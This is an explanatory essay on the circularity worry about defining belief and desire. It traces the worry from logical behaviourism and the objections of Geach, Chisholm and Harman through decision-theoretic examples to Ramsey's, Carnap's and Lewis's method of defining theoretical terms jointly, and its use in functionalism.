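# Ramsification and the circularity worry about belief and desire

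## Why beliefs and desires seem to be defined in a circle

People explain each other's actions by pairing a belief with a desire, as in "she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Neither the belief nor the desire explains the action alone. A philosopher who defines belief by the behaviour it leads to therefore has to mention desire, and one who defines desire in the same way has to mention belief. The circularity worry is that each definition seems to depend on the other. The best-known reply is Ramsification, a method that David Lewis built on an idea of Frank Ramsey's. It defines both words together by taking a theory that contains them, replacing each with a variable, and claiming that there are states which fit the result.

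The worry began as an objection to logical behaviourism, whose defenders hoped to translate all talk about the mind into talk about behaviour.

### Belief, desire and the numbers for them

Belief and desire are both attitudes to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Pia, for example, can believe that it will rain and also want it to rain. On the usual account, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the two attitudes differ in their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire stays unsatisfied until the world matches it.

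Beliefs and desires both come in degrees. Someone who is thirsty, knows there is a drink in the fridge and stays on the couch probably wants to stay put more than they want the drink. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents these degrees with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1, so an agent with credence 0.5 in rain thinks rain is as likely as not. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome compared with other outcomes. Only these comparisons matter, so we can assign 0 to an ordinary outcome and negative numbers to worse ones.

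The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each possible state of the world, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. Suppose a bet gains the agent 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and loses 4 if it lands tails. If the agent has credence 0.5 in heads, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, compared with 0 for declining. The standard theory holds that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The formula determines a choice only given both credences and utilities, as in the umbrella example.

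### Logical behaviourism

Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, two leading logical empiricists, held for a time that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would test it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives Hempel's example from physics, in which a report that the temperature is 23.4 degrees means only that the mercury is level with a certain mark and that other instruments agree. Hempel likewise took the psychological statement "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of test sentences: Paul weeps, Paul makes certain kinds of gestures, and Paul answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong.

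Most people who have a toothache are not being questioned about it, so the translations had to be about dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Glass on a shelf is brittle, for example, because it would break if a stone hit it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Amelia is thirsty" means that if someone offers Amelia water, she will be disposed, all things being equal, to drink it. If the translations worked, they would explain how children learn mental words and how anyone applies them to other people, since the words would be about things that everybody can observe. They would also leave no separate realm of mind for physical science to account for.

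Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gave a readable account of the dispositional idea. Ryle thought of a belief as a set of many different tendencies. In Ryle's example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering-can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings.

### The objection of Chisholm, Geach and Harman

Peter Geach replied to Ryle in *Mental Acts* (1957), in a passage that Ullin Place quotes in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999). Geach argued that nobody can describe the gardener as acting on a belief in rain without taking for granted what the gardener wants. Ryle had tacitly assumed a gardener who wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who wanted it ruined could share the belief and do none of the things Ryle described. Geach also discusses Dr Johnson's penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, which may have begun with Johnson standing bareheaded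 until the threatened shower fell. Johnson expected rain and took no shelter, so only someone who knew that he wished to do penance could have recognised from his behaviour that he expected rain. Place adds the converse point, which Geach left out, that nobody can predict what people will do from what they want without some idea of what they think will get it for them.

Roderick Chisholm reached the same difficulty in *Perceiving* (1957) while defending Franz Brentano's thesis that mental states have objects which need not exist, and that this distinguishes them from anything merely physical. Diogenes, for example, could look for an honest man even if there were none. To give the opposing view its best chance, Chisholm chose expectation, which he thought was among the simplest of these states. An opponent might say that a man expects an event if he is in a bodily state that the event would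 fulfil or that its absence would disrupt. Fulfilment here is something like a psychologist's reinforcement, and disruption is something like surprise or shock. This account may even be right for a dog that hears the dinner bell.

Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, nothing in him is fulfilled, so the definition must require that he perceives her as his aunt. If he believes the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting her there may startle him, so the definition also needs a clause about where he believes he is. If his visit is brief and he does not much care about his aunt, he feels neither reinforcement nor shock, so the definition must add that he is looking for her. Even that fails if he finds something he wants more. Every repair uses a word like "perceives", "believes" or "wants",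 which the definition was meant to avoid. These failures do not prove that no repair could succeed, and Chisholm claimed only "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until somebody carries the programme through.

Asking people what they believe does not avoid the circle, because speech is more behaviour, and to interpret it an observer needs to know what the speaker believes and wants to convey. Chisholm also considered this approach, through an early proposal of Carnap's about the meaning of words. The proposal was roughly that, for a German speaker named Karl, "Hund" applies to whatever would make him answer yes to the question "Hund?". But Karl may mistake a fox for a dog and say yes. Counting only his usual answers does not help if this is the one fox he ever meets, because then his word "Fuchs" does not apply to foxes. The natural correction is that "Hund" applies to what Karl must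 *believe* a thing to be before he will use the word for it, which brings belief back into the definition.

Gilbert Harman later argued that a belief disposes a person to act in a certain way only given certain desires, and that a desire does so only given certain beliefs. For example, what a man does when he hits his thumb with a hammer depends on who he believes is watching and how he wants them to regard him. Harman concluded that "There is no noncircular way to specify the relevant dispositions", at least in purely behavioural terms. Bealer (1978) quotes this passage in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism* and gives his own example. The desire for food leads a person to the refrigerator if they believe there is food inside, and the belief that there is food inside leads them there if they want to eat.

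Bealer also points out that the circularity is just as bad when we consider how the world affects the mind. Going without food produces a desire to eat in someone who believes that food relieves hunger, but may not in someone who believes that food will cause painful cramps. Light reflected from the page of a medical text may produce the belief about cramps, but only if the reader wants to do the reasoning the text requires. So a behaviourist cannot avoid the circle by defining beliefs through their causes instead of their effects.

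The circularity objection defeats any attempt to translate mental words one at a time into purely behavioural terms. It does not affect philosophers who never wanted such a translation. Eric Schwitzgebel, a present-day dispositionalist discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the attitudes, accepts that any description of what a belief disposes someone to do will mention other attitudes, and sees no harm in it. The objection was also not the only reason logical behaviourism was abandoned. According to the encyclopedia's entry on behaviourism, Carnap and Hempel dropped the doctrine when they dropped the theory of meaning behind it.

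### The umbrella in numbers

Replacing words like "belief" and "want" with credences and utilities makes the difficulty sharper, so it doesn't come from the vagueness of those words.

Let an umbrella cost 2 units of bother to carry, whatever the weather. Getting wet costs d units, staying dry without the umbrella costs nothing, and the umbrella always works. The agent's credence in rain is p. Then the expected utilities are:

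- taking the umbrella: −2
- leaving it at home: p × (−d) + (1 − p) × 0 = −pd

The agent takes the umbrella when −2 is greater than −pd, which is to say when pd exceeds 2.

Consider two commuters. One has credence p = 0.5 in rain and mildly dislikes getting wet, with d = 10. The other has credence p = 0.1 but is carrying a manuscript and dreads getting wet, with d = 50. For both, pd is 5, and both take the umbrella. Varying the disutility of taking the umbrella doesn't distinguish them, because both take it at 4, both leave it at 6, and both are indifferent at 5.

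We can infer from the choices the product of p and d, which is 5. Someone who already knew that d was 10 could divide 5 by 10 to get the credence p, and someone who already knew that the credence was 0.1 could divide 5 by 0.1 to get d.

A different choice could distinguish these two commuters, but only if we make assumptions about their desires. Suppose each can stake 1 unit for a prize worth 3 units if it rains. The chance of winning is worth 1.5 units to the commuter who thinks rain as likely as not and 0.3 to the other, so only the first accepts. This reasoning assumes that the prize is worth 3 units to each of them, whether the day is wet or dry. There is a general proof that without some restriction of this kind, choices always fit many pairs of credences and utilities.

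### Three different worries

By this point there are three complaints in play, and discussions of the subject often slide from one to another.

Definitional circularity is an objection about meaning. If "belief" means a state that produces certain behaviour given certain desires, and "desire" means a state that produces certain behaviour given certain beliefs, then someone who understood neither word would learn nothing from the two definitions. Harman and Chisholm ask whether the words can be given a meaning at all in this way.

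Underdetermination is a problem about evidence. Even when the words are perfectly clear, what an observer sees can fit several different assignments of beliefs and desires. The umbrella example shows this and, on one reading, so does a case of Ned Block's in the entry on behaviourism. In Block's case, a disposition to wince and groan could come from pain together with ordinary preferences, or from no pain together with an overwhelming desire to seem in pain. Block used the case against behaviourist definitions, but it shows equally well that behaviour can mislead anyone trying to find out who is in pain. This is one reason people confuse the complaint about definitions with the one about evidence.

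Dependence concerns whether one of the states themselves is more basic, so that the other exists only because of it, or whether the two are equally basic. Lewis came close to this question in a passage about experiences that Bealer quotes. He observed that a behaviourist may define experiences in terms of one another only if the cross-references can in principle be removed, which requires that experiences fall into a "hierarchy of definitional priority". Lewis thought his own approach did not need a hierarchy. But he was discussing the order of definitions, and two words could be definable only together even if one of the states they name were more fundamental.

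An answer to one of these need not answer the others. Even if we had a faultless definition of credence and utility, the two commuters would still make the same choices at every price, and an observer could not use the definition to work out which of them has just gone out with the umbrella. Conversely, experimenters can find out what a rat expects without defining belief or desire. Those who study learning in rats usually keep the animals well below their normal body weight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and so can assume that the rats want the food. A rat's route through a maze is then decent evidence of where it expects the food to be.

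Place's reply to Geach shows why the distinction matters. Some philosophers thought Geach's objection decisively refuted Ryle. Place answered that in science an outcome often depends on two complementary properties. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict the current. Nobody concludes that voltage is a suspect notion. This is a fair defence of dispositions that show themselves only jointly. But 10 volts across 5 ohms and 50 volts across 25 ohms both drive a current of 2 amperes, just as the two commuters both take the umbrella. Physicists can tell the two circuits apart because they have other ways to measure voltage. The analogy does not settle whether there is anything comparable for desire.

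A definition of belief can depend on desire without being circular. In 1946 R. B. Braithwaite proposed a definition of belief that uses desire, or what he called a person's springs of action: roughly, a man believes a proposition if, when it matters, he acts in a way that will tend to satisfy his springs of action if the proposition is true and will not if it is false. Chisholm objected that someone may believe, correctly, that the water below Niagara Falls is deep, wish to survive a trip over the edge, and still act in a way that does not help them survive. If the definition works despite this objection, it puts desire first, and it is not circular provided that somebody can explain desire without mentioning belief. But an observer who sees a commuter pick up an umbrella still cannot use the definition to work out what the commuter believes without knowing how much the commuter minds the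 rain.

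## Defining several terms at once: Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis

Braithwaite's definition of belief puts desire first. Another approach is to define the two words together, and the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 show how this can work. We can rewrite them as x = 10 − y and y = x − 2, so we seem to need each unknown before we can find the other. This circularity is harmless, because the two equations together determine both numbers, x = 6 and y = 4. We can find x first by adding the equations, which gives 2x = 12, or y first by subtracting them, which gives 2y = 8.

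Two equations in two unknowns can have one solution, many or none. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20, because the equations are equivalent, and no pair satisfies x + y = 10 and x + y = 12. In the umbrella example, we had only one equation, pd = 5, for two unknowns. So whether a joint definition picks anything out depends on how much the theory behind it contains, and on what the world is like.

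Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis developed the method for new words in science, such as "electron", and Lewis also applied it to words for mental states.

### Ramsey's three places

Ramsey wrote *Theories* in 1929. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he died in January 1930, and his friend Braithwaite published the paper afterwards.

Ramsey begins with a "primary system", the facts a theorist wants to explain, stated in words we already understand. The theorist introduces new functions, which make up a "secondary system", and lays down axioms about them. A "dictionary" gives each old term an equivalent in the new terms.

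In Ramsey's example, a man sees blue, red or nothing at each moment. He sometimes feels his eyes open or shut, and sometimes steps forward or backward. A theorist explains all this by supposing that he walks round a ring of three places. Place 1 is always blue, place 2 is blue and red at alternate moments, and nobody has found a law for place 3. The new terms describe where the man is, what colour each place is, and whether his eyes are open. One line of the dictionary is that he sees blue exactly when his eyes are open and the place where he is is blue. From the dictionary and axioms we can deduce laws that contain none of the new terms, for example that the man never feels his eyes open twice without feeling them shut in between.

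Ramsey asked whether we could reverse the dictionary and define the new terms by the old ones. He put the theory into equations and tried to solve them. We can work out how far round the ring the man has moved by adding up his steps, but not where he started, and the equations by themselves do not determine the colours of the places at all. There are too many unknowns, because the old vocabulary has three functions and the new one has, in effect, five. Ramsey thought every useful theory has a surplus of unknowns like this.

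He then tried to define the new terms by the evidence for them, as Hempel did with Paul's toothache. Suppose "place 2 is blue" means that the man's experiences, together with the theory, prove that place 2 is blue. If he never opens his eyes at place 2, they never prove this, so by this definition place 2 is never blue. But then place 2 does not alternate in color, and one of the theory's axioms is false even though nothing the man has experienced counts against it.

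Definitions that go case by case can avoid this, and Ramsey thought that one could always construct them if the facts were finite in number. But they are complicated and arbitrary. A theorist might stipulate, for example, that place 3 is red whenever nobody sees it to be blue. If she later discovers that place 3 follows a cycle of colours, she will want simply to add an axiom, but her definition makes the new axiom false. She would have to change the definition, and with it the meaning of the whole theory.

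Ramsey concluded that we can use a theory without defining its terms. Instead, we write "there are functions α, β and γ such that" in front of the dictionary and axioms. Philosophers now call the result a Ramsey sentence. Ramsey compared it with a story that begins "Once upon a time". A sentence from the middle of such a story is not true or false by itself, but we can reason about the characters just as well as if we knew who they were, provided we keep to one story. In the same way, every further claim about α, β and γ has to go inside the original "there are". Suppose that nobody is looking at place 3 at noon. If we gave each claim its own "there are", then "place 3 is blue at noon" and "place 3 is not blue at noon" could both be true, because some functions that satisfy the theory make it blue then and others make it red.

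### Carnap separates meaning from fact

Carnap arrived at the same idea in the 1950s and believed it was new. He learned that Ramsey had it first through an article in which Hempel mentioned Ramsey. Carnap looked up the passage in his own copy of Ramsey's book and found it "neatly underlined by myself". He described this in a letter to Hempel, which Psillos (2000) published in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* together with a lecture Carnap gave at Santa Barbara in December 1959.

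Carnap wanted to know which parts of a scientific theory are true because of what its words mean, as "No bachelor is married" is, and which are true because of the facts. The postulates of physics seem to do both jobs at once. They are how we learn what "temperature" means, and they also help us to forecast tomorrow's weather. Hempel doubted that anyone could pull the two jobs apart. In the Santa Barbara lecture Carnap did so by dividing the theory in a new way. Let t be short for the whole list of new terms, and write the theory as T[t]. Let T[x] be the same thing with a variable in the place of each new term. Carnap's two parts are:

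- the Ramsey sentence, ∃x T[x]: there are some things of which the theory is true;
- what Lewis later called the Carnap sentence, ∃x T[x] → T[t]: if there are such things, then the theory is true of the things that t names.

The Ramsey sentence is the claim that there are things of which the theory is true. The Carnap sentence is the claim that if there are such things, the theory is true of what t names. Together they are equivalent to the original theory, T[t], because they jointly imply it and it implies each of them. The Ramsey sentence has all the consequences that the theory has in the old vocabulary, so Carnap took it to hold the theory's factual content.

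The Carnap sentence has no factual content, and Carnap tested this by forming its own Ramsey sentence. Replacing t by a variable gives "there are some things y such that, if the theory is true of anything, it is true of y". This is always true. If the theory is true of some things, we can choose those for y, and if it is true of nothing, the conditional holds whatever we choose.

Carnap then noticed a practical difficulty in Ramsey's proposal to do without the new terms. Suppose a newspaper reports that the temperature in Santa Barbara yesterday was 70. "There is a quantity whose value in Santa Barbara yesterday was 70" does not capture the report, because the quantity could be something other than temperature. To rule that out, the newspaper would have to print all the relevant physics inside the same "there is". Carnap therefore looked for an explicit definition of each term.

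Carnap defined the new terms using the ε-operator, a device of the mathematician David Hilbert's. The expression εx F(x) stands for some F or other, if there are any, and leaves open which. Carnap defined the list of new terms as εx T[x], in effect "a list of things of which the theory is true". He admitted that such a definition is peculiar. If we introduce a as an ε-expression for a number that is 1, 2 or 3, no discovery could show whether a is 1, because the meaning of a doesn't specify which of the three it is. Carnap considered this an advantage, because physicists want to be able to add postulates later that make their existing terms more specific.

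As Psillos points out, Lewis replaces Carnap's indefinite description, "a list of things of which the theory is true", with a definite one, "the list".

### The detective's story

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explains the method with a murder story. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house to explain Mr Body's death. He says that X, Y and Z planned it together. X had been Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields seventeen years before, and Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic. X then gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and when the bomb went off, X fired three shots into the study. The detective has not explained who X, Y and Z are, and nobody present has used these names before, so the listeners know what the names mean only from the story.

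The names "X", "Y" and "Z" are T-terms, the words a theory introduces. Every other word in the story is an O-term, a word the listeners already understood. The O does not stand for "observational". If the detective calculates the path of a bullet, his O-terms include mathematical ones, and they may also include words like "because". Lewis's division depends only on which words were understood before the theory was introduced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) counts this as an improvement on Carnap, who divided words by whether they describe what we can observe and conceded that the boundary was a matter of degree.

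Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already set out the general construction. With the modified Ramsey sentence from his later paper, it goes as follows:

1. Join the whole story into one long sentence that contains the T-terms. This is the postulate, T[t], where t is short for the list "X, Y, Z".
2. Replace "X" by the variable x₁ wherever it occurs, "Y" by x₂ and "Z" by x₃. This gives the realization formula, T[x], which begins "x₁, x₂ and x₃ planned the murder of Mr Body together". Any list of three people that makes it true, in that order, is a realization of the story.
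3. Put "there exist" in front. This gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃x T[x], which is true if the story has at least one realization.
4. Strengthen "there exist" to "there exist exactly one list". This gives the modified Ramsey sentence, ∃₁x T[x], which is true if the story has one realization and no more.
5. Define the T-terms as the members of that list: t = ιx T[x], where ι means "the one and only". So "X" names the first person on the list, "Y" the second and "Z" the third.

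Now suppose the listeners find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because X is by definition the first member of the only list that fits the story. Lewis thinks that scientists discover what light is in the same way. In his view, "light is electromagnetic radiation" follows from the meaning of "light" and what scientists have learned about radiation, whereas on the usual view they adopt it as an extra assumption because it makes their theories simpler.

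Lewis's construction assumes that all T-terms in the postulate are names. This is not a real restriction, since we can rewrite "is an electron" as "has the property of electronhood". It also assumes that the postulate is false if any T-term names nothing. This assumption fails for sentences like "There is no such substance as phlogiston", which is true because "phlogiston" names nothing, but nobody introduces a new term by denying that it names anything.

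The assumption that matters most for later arguments is that T-terms occur in the postulate *purely referentially*. This means that the truth of the sentence depends only on what the T-term names, so we can replace the term with another name for the same thing, or put a variable in its place and write "there exists" in front. Suppose the butler believes the detective but has no idea that X is Plum. Then "The butler believes that X fired the shots" is true and "The butler believes that Plum fired the shots" is false, although X is Plum. On this reading "X" does not occur purely referentially, and Lewis's method could not handle a story that contained the sentence. The problem will hardly ever arise for a theory about hormones, but it might for a theory of the mind, because people have beliefs about their own beliefs and desires.

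### Why the definitions are not circular

Suppose the detective had tried to define his names one at a time. X, he might explain, is the person who gave Z the lead pipe, and Z is the person who got the lead pipe from X. A listener who understood neither name would learn nothing, and this is Harman's complaint about belief and desire. When we write out Lewis's definition of "X" in full, it is:

X is the first member of the only ordered triple that satisfies the formula T[x₁, x₂, x₃], where all three members are people.

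When we replaced the T-terms with variables, we removed all of them from the story. T[x₁, x₂, x₃] contains only variables and O-terms, such as "lead pipe", "attic" and "Mr Body". The rest of the definition consists of the logical expressions "there are", "for any", "exactly when" and "is", so the defining side contains none of the names "X", "Y" and "Z". The definitions of "Y" and "Z" are the same except that they pick out y₂ and y₃. Anyone who understands the O-terms can therefore understand "X" without first understanding "Y" or "Z", so the definitions are not circular.

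The names still depend on one another in a different way. The definition of "X" includes everything in the story about the other two conspirators, with variables in place of their names. If Plum fired the shots but nobody did anything like setting a bomb, then no three people fit the story, and "X" names nobody, not even Plum. Lewis's T-terms likewise either all name something or all name nothing.

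The proof also requires that we understand the O-terms independently of the T-terms. "Planned the murder" can be an O-term in the detective's story because his listeners already know what planning is. It couldn't be one in a theory meant to introduce the words "belief" and "desire", since nobody can plan a murder without believing and wanting things. Chisholm's attempts to define expectation failed for this reason. The method produces definitions that contain no T-terms, but somebody still has to supply a theory whose O-terms can be understood without them.

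A definition of this kind should not be false merely because the theory is, so Lewis uses a logic of Dana Scott's in which an identity is true if neither side names anything and false if only one side does. If nobody fits the detective's story, "X" names nothing, and neither does the long description that defines it, so the definition is still true. It would be false on Bertrand Russell's better-known theory of descriptions, in which a sentence containing "the so-and-so" implies that there is one. With Scott's logic, the definitions imply nothing in the old vocabulary except truths of logic, so the claim that somebody did all this is part of the detective's theory but not of his definitions.

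Since we can always replace "X" with its definition, we could say that Lewis has eliminated the T-terms, but he preferred to call the result a "vindication" of them. Instrumentalists regard a theory as only a device for calculating predictions, with terms that name nothing. Lewis replied that if the O-terms have meanings and we can use them to define the T-terms, then the T-terms are just as meaningful. If the theory is true, the things it posits exist. They need not be a special kind of thing, since X turns out to be an ordinary person called Plum.

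### One realization, none or several

If a theory has exactly one realization, Carnap and Lewis agree about what its terms name. They differ about the other cases.

Suppose first that nobody did anything like what the detective described. The Carnap sentence begins "if there are such things", so when there are none it puts no limit on what the T-terms name. Lewis thought this too cautious, and held that the terms of a theory with no realization name nothing. Chemists, for example, introduced "phlogiston" for a substance that was supposed to escape when things burn. They were wrong, and we conclude that there is no phlogiston. It would be odd to say instead that phlogiston is something but that we have no hope of finding out what.

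Hilary Putnam had objected to Carnap that this sort of account makes the terms of a false theory meaningless. Lewis answered that we understand "the moon of Venus" even though it names nothing, because we know what it would name if Venus had a moon. In the same way, we know who X would be in any possible world where the detective's story is true of just three people.

A good story may also contain a small mistake. Perhaps Y went up to the attic at 11:37 and not at 11:17. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but it would be absurd to deny that X is Plum because the detective got a time wrong. Plum, Peacock and Mustard are what Lewis calls a near-realization, because the story is true of them once we correct or delete the error. He lets the T-terms name the members of the nearest realization, provided it is near enough and no other is equally near. In the 1970 paper he suggests that we could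 treat a slightly weaker theory, one true of exactly the near-realizations, as the theory that really introduced the terms. Lewis does not say how near is near enough. He considers the notion "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". It is easy to understand when the only mistake is a wrong time in a murder story, but less so when a theory has many mistakes of different sizes.

The disagreement with Carnap is sharpest when a theory has several realizations. If we replace our second equation with xy = 24, we have x + y = 10 and xy = 24, so x can be 6 and y 4, or the other way round. By Carnap's definition, x is one of these two numbers, and there is no fact about which. Lewis's definition requires exactly one pair to satisfy the equations, so "x" names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

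Lewis objected that Carnap's account counts a theory with several realizations as true, even though its terms name either nothing or things picked arbitrarily. He thought this conceded too much to instrumentalists and conflicted with our impression that we understand the terms of a true theory without making any arbitrary choice. He preferred to count such a theory as false, because he thought that a theorist who uses new names as if they were well defined implicitly claims that there is exactly one list of things for them to name. He therefore used the modified Ramsey sentence, which is slightly stronger than Ramsey's own.

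In the detective's case, suppose that Green, White and Scarlet also fit every detail. Lewis thinks we would be most inclined to call the story false and to deny that "X", "Y" and "Z" name anybody. The same goes if the two lists overlap, for example if the second is Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock is Y on both lists, but Lewis's definition requires that only one list fit the story, so even "Y" names nobody.

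These verdicts are less obvious than the one about phlogiston. Someone who learned that two gangs had each done all this might well say that the detective was right and had just missed the second gang. Lewis accepted that his claim was an empirical one about how we use words. He wrote that if people would still call a theory true after coming to believe that it had several realizations, then Carnap was right and he himself was wrong. If they could not decide, the two accounts would be rival proposals for tidying up our language. Lewis's would have the advantage of defining every term fully, and Carnap's of letting us accept theories with several realizations.

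Lewis saw no need to accept multiple realizations, because he thought scientists could reasonably hope that a good theory in fact has only one, even if it could have had more. One of his examples is a theory that posits certain hormones, substances of unknown composition that particular cells secrete and that regulate particular reactions in the body. Biochemists may later find substances with known formulas that do all of this. To rule out a second realization, they also need to know, for example, that a certain gland secretes nothing else, and they often do know such things.

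A stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none, just as adding equations reduces the number of solutions and may leave none. It also helps secure a unique realization that Lewis's O-terms keep their ordinary meanings when we apply them to hidden things. For example, "is bigger than" means the same for molecules as for houses. Lewis pointed out that John Winnie's proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realizations works only if we let the meanings of such terms vary.

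The old vocabulary is poorer in Ramsey's theory of the three places. If γ, α and β can be any functions that fit the dictionary and axioms, the theory has many realizations, because place 3 can have either colour whenever nobody is looking at it. By Lewis's rule, its terms would then name nothing. Ramsey could accept this, since he never claimed that they named anything in particular. Someone who wants to use Lewis's definitions needs either a richer theory or a richer old vocabulary than Ramsey's man has.

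### When the theory grows

Ramsey and Carnap both worried about what happens to explicit definitions when someone adds to a theory. According to Psillos, if terms refer to the only things that satisfy a theory's postulates, their reference must change when scientists add new postulates.

This does not follow for mere additions. Anything that realizes the longer theory also realizes the shorter one, since the longer theory includes it. So if the detective's story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and he adds that X is left-handed, the longer story is true either of the same three people or of nobody. Lewis's definition also avoids the arbitrary stipulation that caused the trouble about place 3, and leaves further facts about X to be discovered.

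Corrections are harder to handle, and scientists make them all the time. Lewis considered two policies. If we always define a term by the currently accepted version of the theory, its meaning changes with every correction, usually without anyone noticing, and two physicists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant mean different things by their words. If we keep to the original version, the meaning stays the same, but we need near-realizations, because after the first correction we no longer believe that the original theory is true of anything. We also have to accept that a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought that either policy was defensible, though both had drawbacks. He hoped that the right answer was somewhere between them, but admitted that he did not know what it would be.

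## Belief and desire as jointly defined causal roles

To define "belief" and "desire" by his method, Lewis needed a theory that contains both words and whose O-terms we can understand without them. He proposed that everyone already knows such a theory, and that it gives the words their meaning. People know roughly what makes someone believe it will rain, what makes someone want to stay dry, and what the two lead to.

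### Common sense as a theory

We begin by collecting all the platitudes we can think of about how stimuli, mental states and bodily movements cause one another. Many might have the form "when someone is in a certain combination of mental states and receives certain stimuli, they tend, with a certain probability, to go into certain other mental states and to move in certain ways". Lewis adds platitudes that classify one mental state as a kind of another, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". He includes only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, because this is how speakers know what their words mean.

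The platitudes together form Lewis's postulate. Its T-terms are the names of mental states, and its O-terms need only describe stimuli, responses, and causal relations between these and states whose nature we leave open. Chisholm objected that repairing a behaviorist definition of one mental word brings in another. In Lewis's postulate, such a repair just adds a clause, and Ramsification replaces the new word with a variable, as it does the other mental words.

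Some of what we all think we know about the mind may be false, so Lewis prefers a looser postulate that requires only most of the platitudes to hold. With three platitudes, A, B and C, the postulate would be "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which can be true even if one platitude is false.

Nobody actually introduced mental words through a new theory. In Wilfrid Sellars's story, our ancestors could talk only about outward things until a genius posited mental states to explain behaviour. Lewis calls the story a myth, but a good one if our words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He adopts this as a working hypothesis and admits that he has not tested it. His only evidence is that so many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible. If mental words are T-terms, then by definition either pain does not exist or most of our platitudes about pain are true. This would explain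 why "pain makes people wince" sounds like part of the meaning of "pain", even though someone in pain may not wince.

Lewis also points out in a note that circular definitions can be correct. We might define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause in people who see them in good light, and define red as the property of things that tends to cause that sensation. Both definitions could be true, although nobody could learn both words from them alone. Similarly, it may be true that beliefs are what guide people in acting on their desires and that desires are what move people to act on their beliefs. But we would still need definitions of Lewis's kind to teach the words to someone who knows neither.

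The method also helps with a puzzle about explanation. Many philosophers thought that explaining an event requires a general law, but "She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry" mentions none. If Lewis is right, the sentence implies the laws it needs. She can have beliefs and desires only if some of her states fill the roles in the postulate, and they fill those roles only if laws connect them with behaviour.

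### The role and the state that fills it

Lewis defines pain as whatever state fills a certain causal role, just as X is whoever did certain things in the detective's story. If physiologists discover that a particular neural state fills that role, then pain is that state. The same reasoning applies to belief and desire.

Many other functionalists, including Hilary Putnam in his early work, think that to be in pain is to have *some state or other* that fills the role. The difference matters for creatures with different bodies. Suppose that C-fibres firing fills the role of pain in humans and something else fills it in Martians. (Philosophers use "C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever physiologists find in humans.) On Lewis's view, human pain and Martian pain are then different states, whereas on the other view, a human and a Martian in pain share the property of having some state that fills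 that role.

The possibility of Martians seems to conflict with Lewis's requirement that a theory have only one realization. He avoids the conflict by allowing that an identification may hold only for a species, or even for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that functionalists generally do the same, and require only that the definitions have a unique realization in each individual.

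### Common sense or science

An earlier version of functionalism did not use Ramsey sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Putnam compared the mind to a computer with a table of instructions, each of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output." Each state in the table is a state of the whole machine. Someone who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry is therefore in a single table state, whereas a Ramsey sentence can have separate variables for the belief and the desire.

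Functionalists disagree about which theory to put into the Ramsey sentence. Analytic functionalists, such as Lewis, use common-sense psychology, because they want to say what mental words mean. Psychofunctionalists, such as Jerry Fodor, use the results of scientific psychology. On their view, we have to discover what belief is, much as chemists discovered what water is.

Suppose psychologists find that human beliefs fade at a certain rate unless something reminds us of them. If this law is part of the definition of belief, a Martian whose belief-like states never fade has no beliefs, which is hard to accept. A common-sense definition contains no such law, so Lewis can count the Martian as a believer. But it also has fewer clauses, so it is more likely to have several realizations. The common-sense version is the relevant answer to Harman, because children understand "want" and "think" without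 knowing any laboratory results.

### A theory about umbrellas

The smallest theory that could introduce the words "belief" and "desire" has one clause: x and y together cause a person to take an umbrella, and neither does so alone. Suppose N₁ and N₂, two of Pia's brain states, are the only pair of her states that fits this description. We would call N₁ her belief that it will rain and N₂ her desire to stay dry.

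The theory is true if x is N₁ and y is N₂, and also if x is N₂ and y is N₁, because the order makes no difference to what the two states cause together. So the theory has two realizations, and by Lewis's rule neither "x" nor "y" names anything, even though Pia has both states and they cause what they should.

Dropping Lewis's rule does not help. Bealer defines belief and desire jointly, in a form that goes back to R. M. Martin and does not require a unique realization. A person has a belief if there are *some* x and y that fit the theory and the person is in x. Under our one-clause theory, N₁ and N₂ are then both beliefs, because each comes first in one of the two realizations. Each is also a desire, because it comes second in the other. The words now name something, but they no longer differ in meaning. The umbrella arithmetic had the same symmetry, since pd equals dp and we cannot tell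 from the product of 5 which factor is the credence.

Now add two clauses: dark clouds cause x, and a past chill causes y. Clouds cause N₁ and not N₂, and the chill Pia caught last winter causes N₂ and not N₁, so only one order fits. We can define Pia's belief as follows:

In exactly one pair of states, dark clouds cause the first, a past chill causes the second, and the two together cause umbrella-taking, though neither does so alone. The belief is the first state in that pair.

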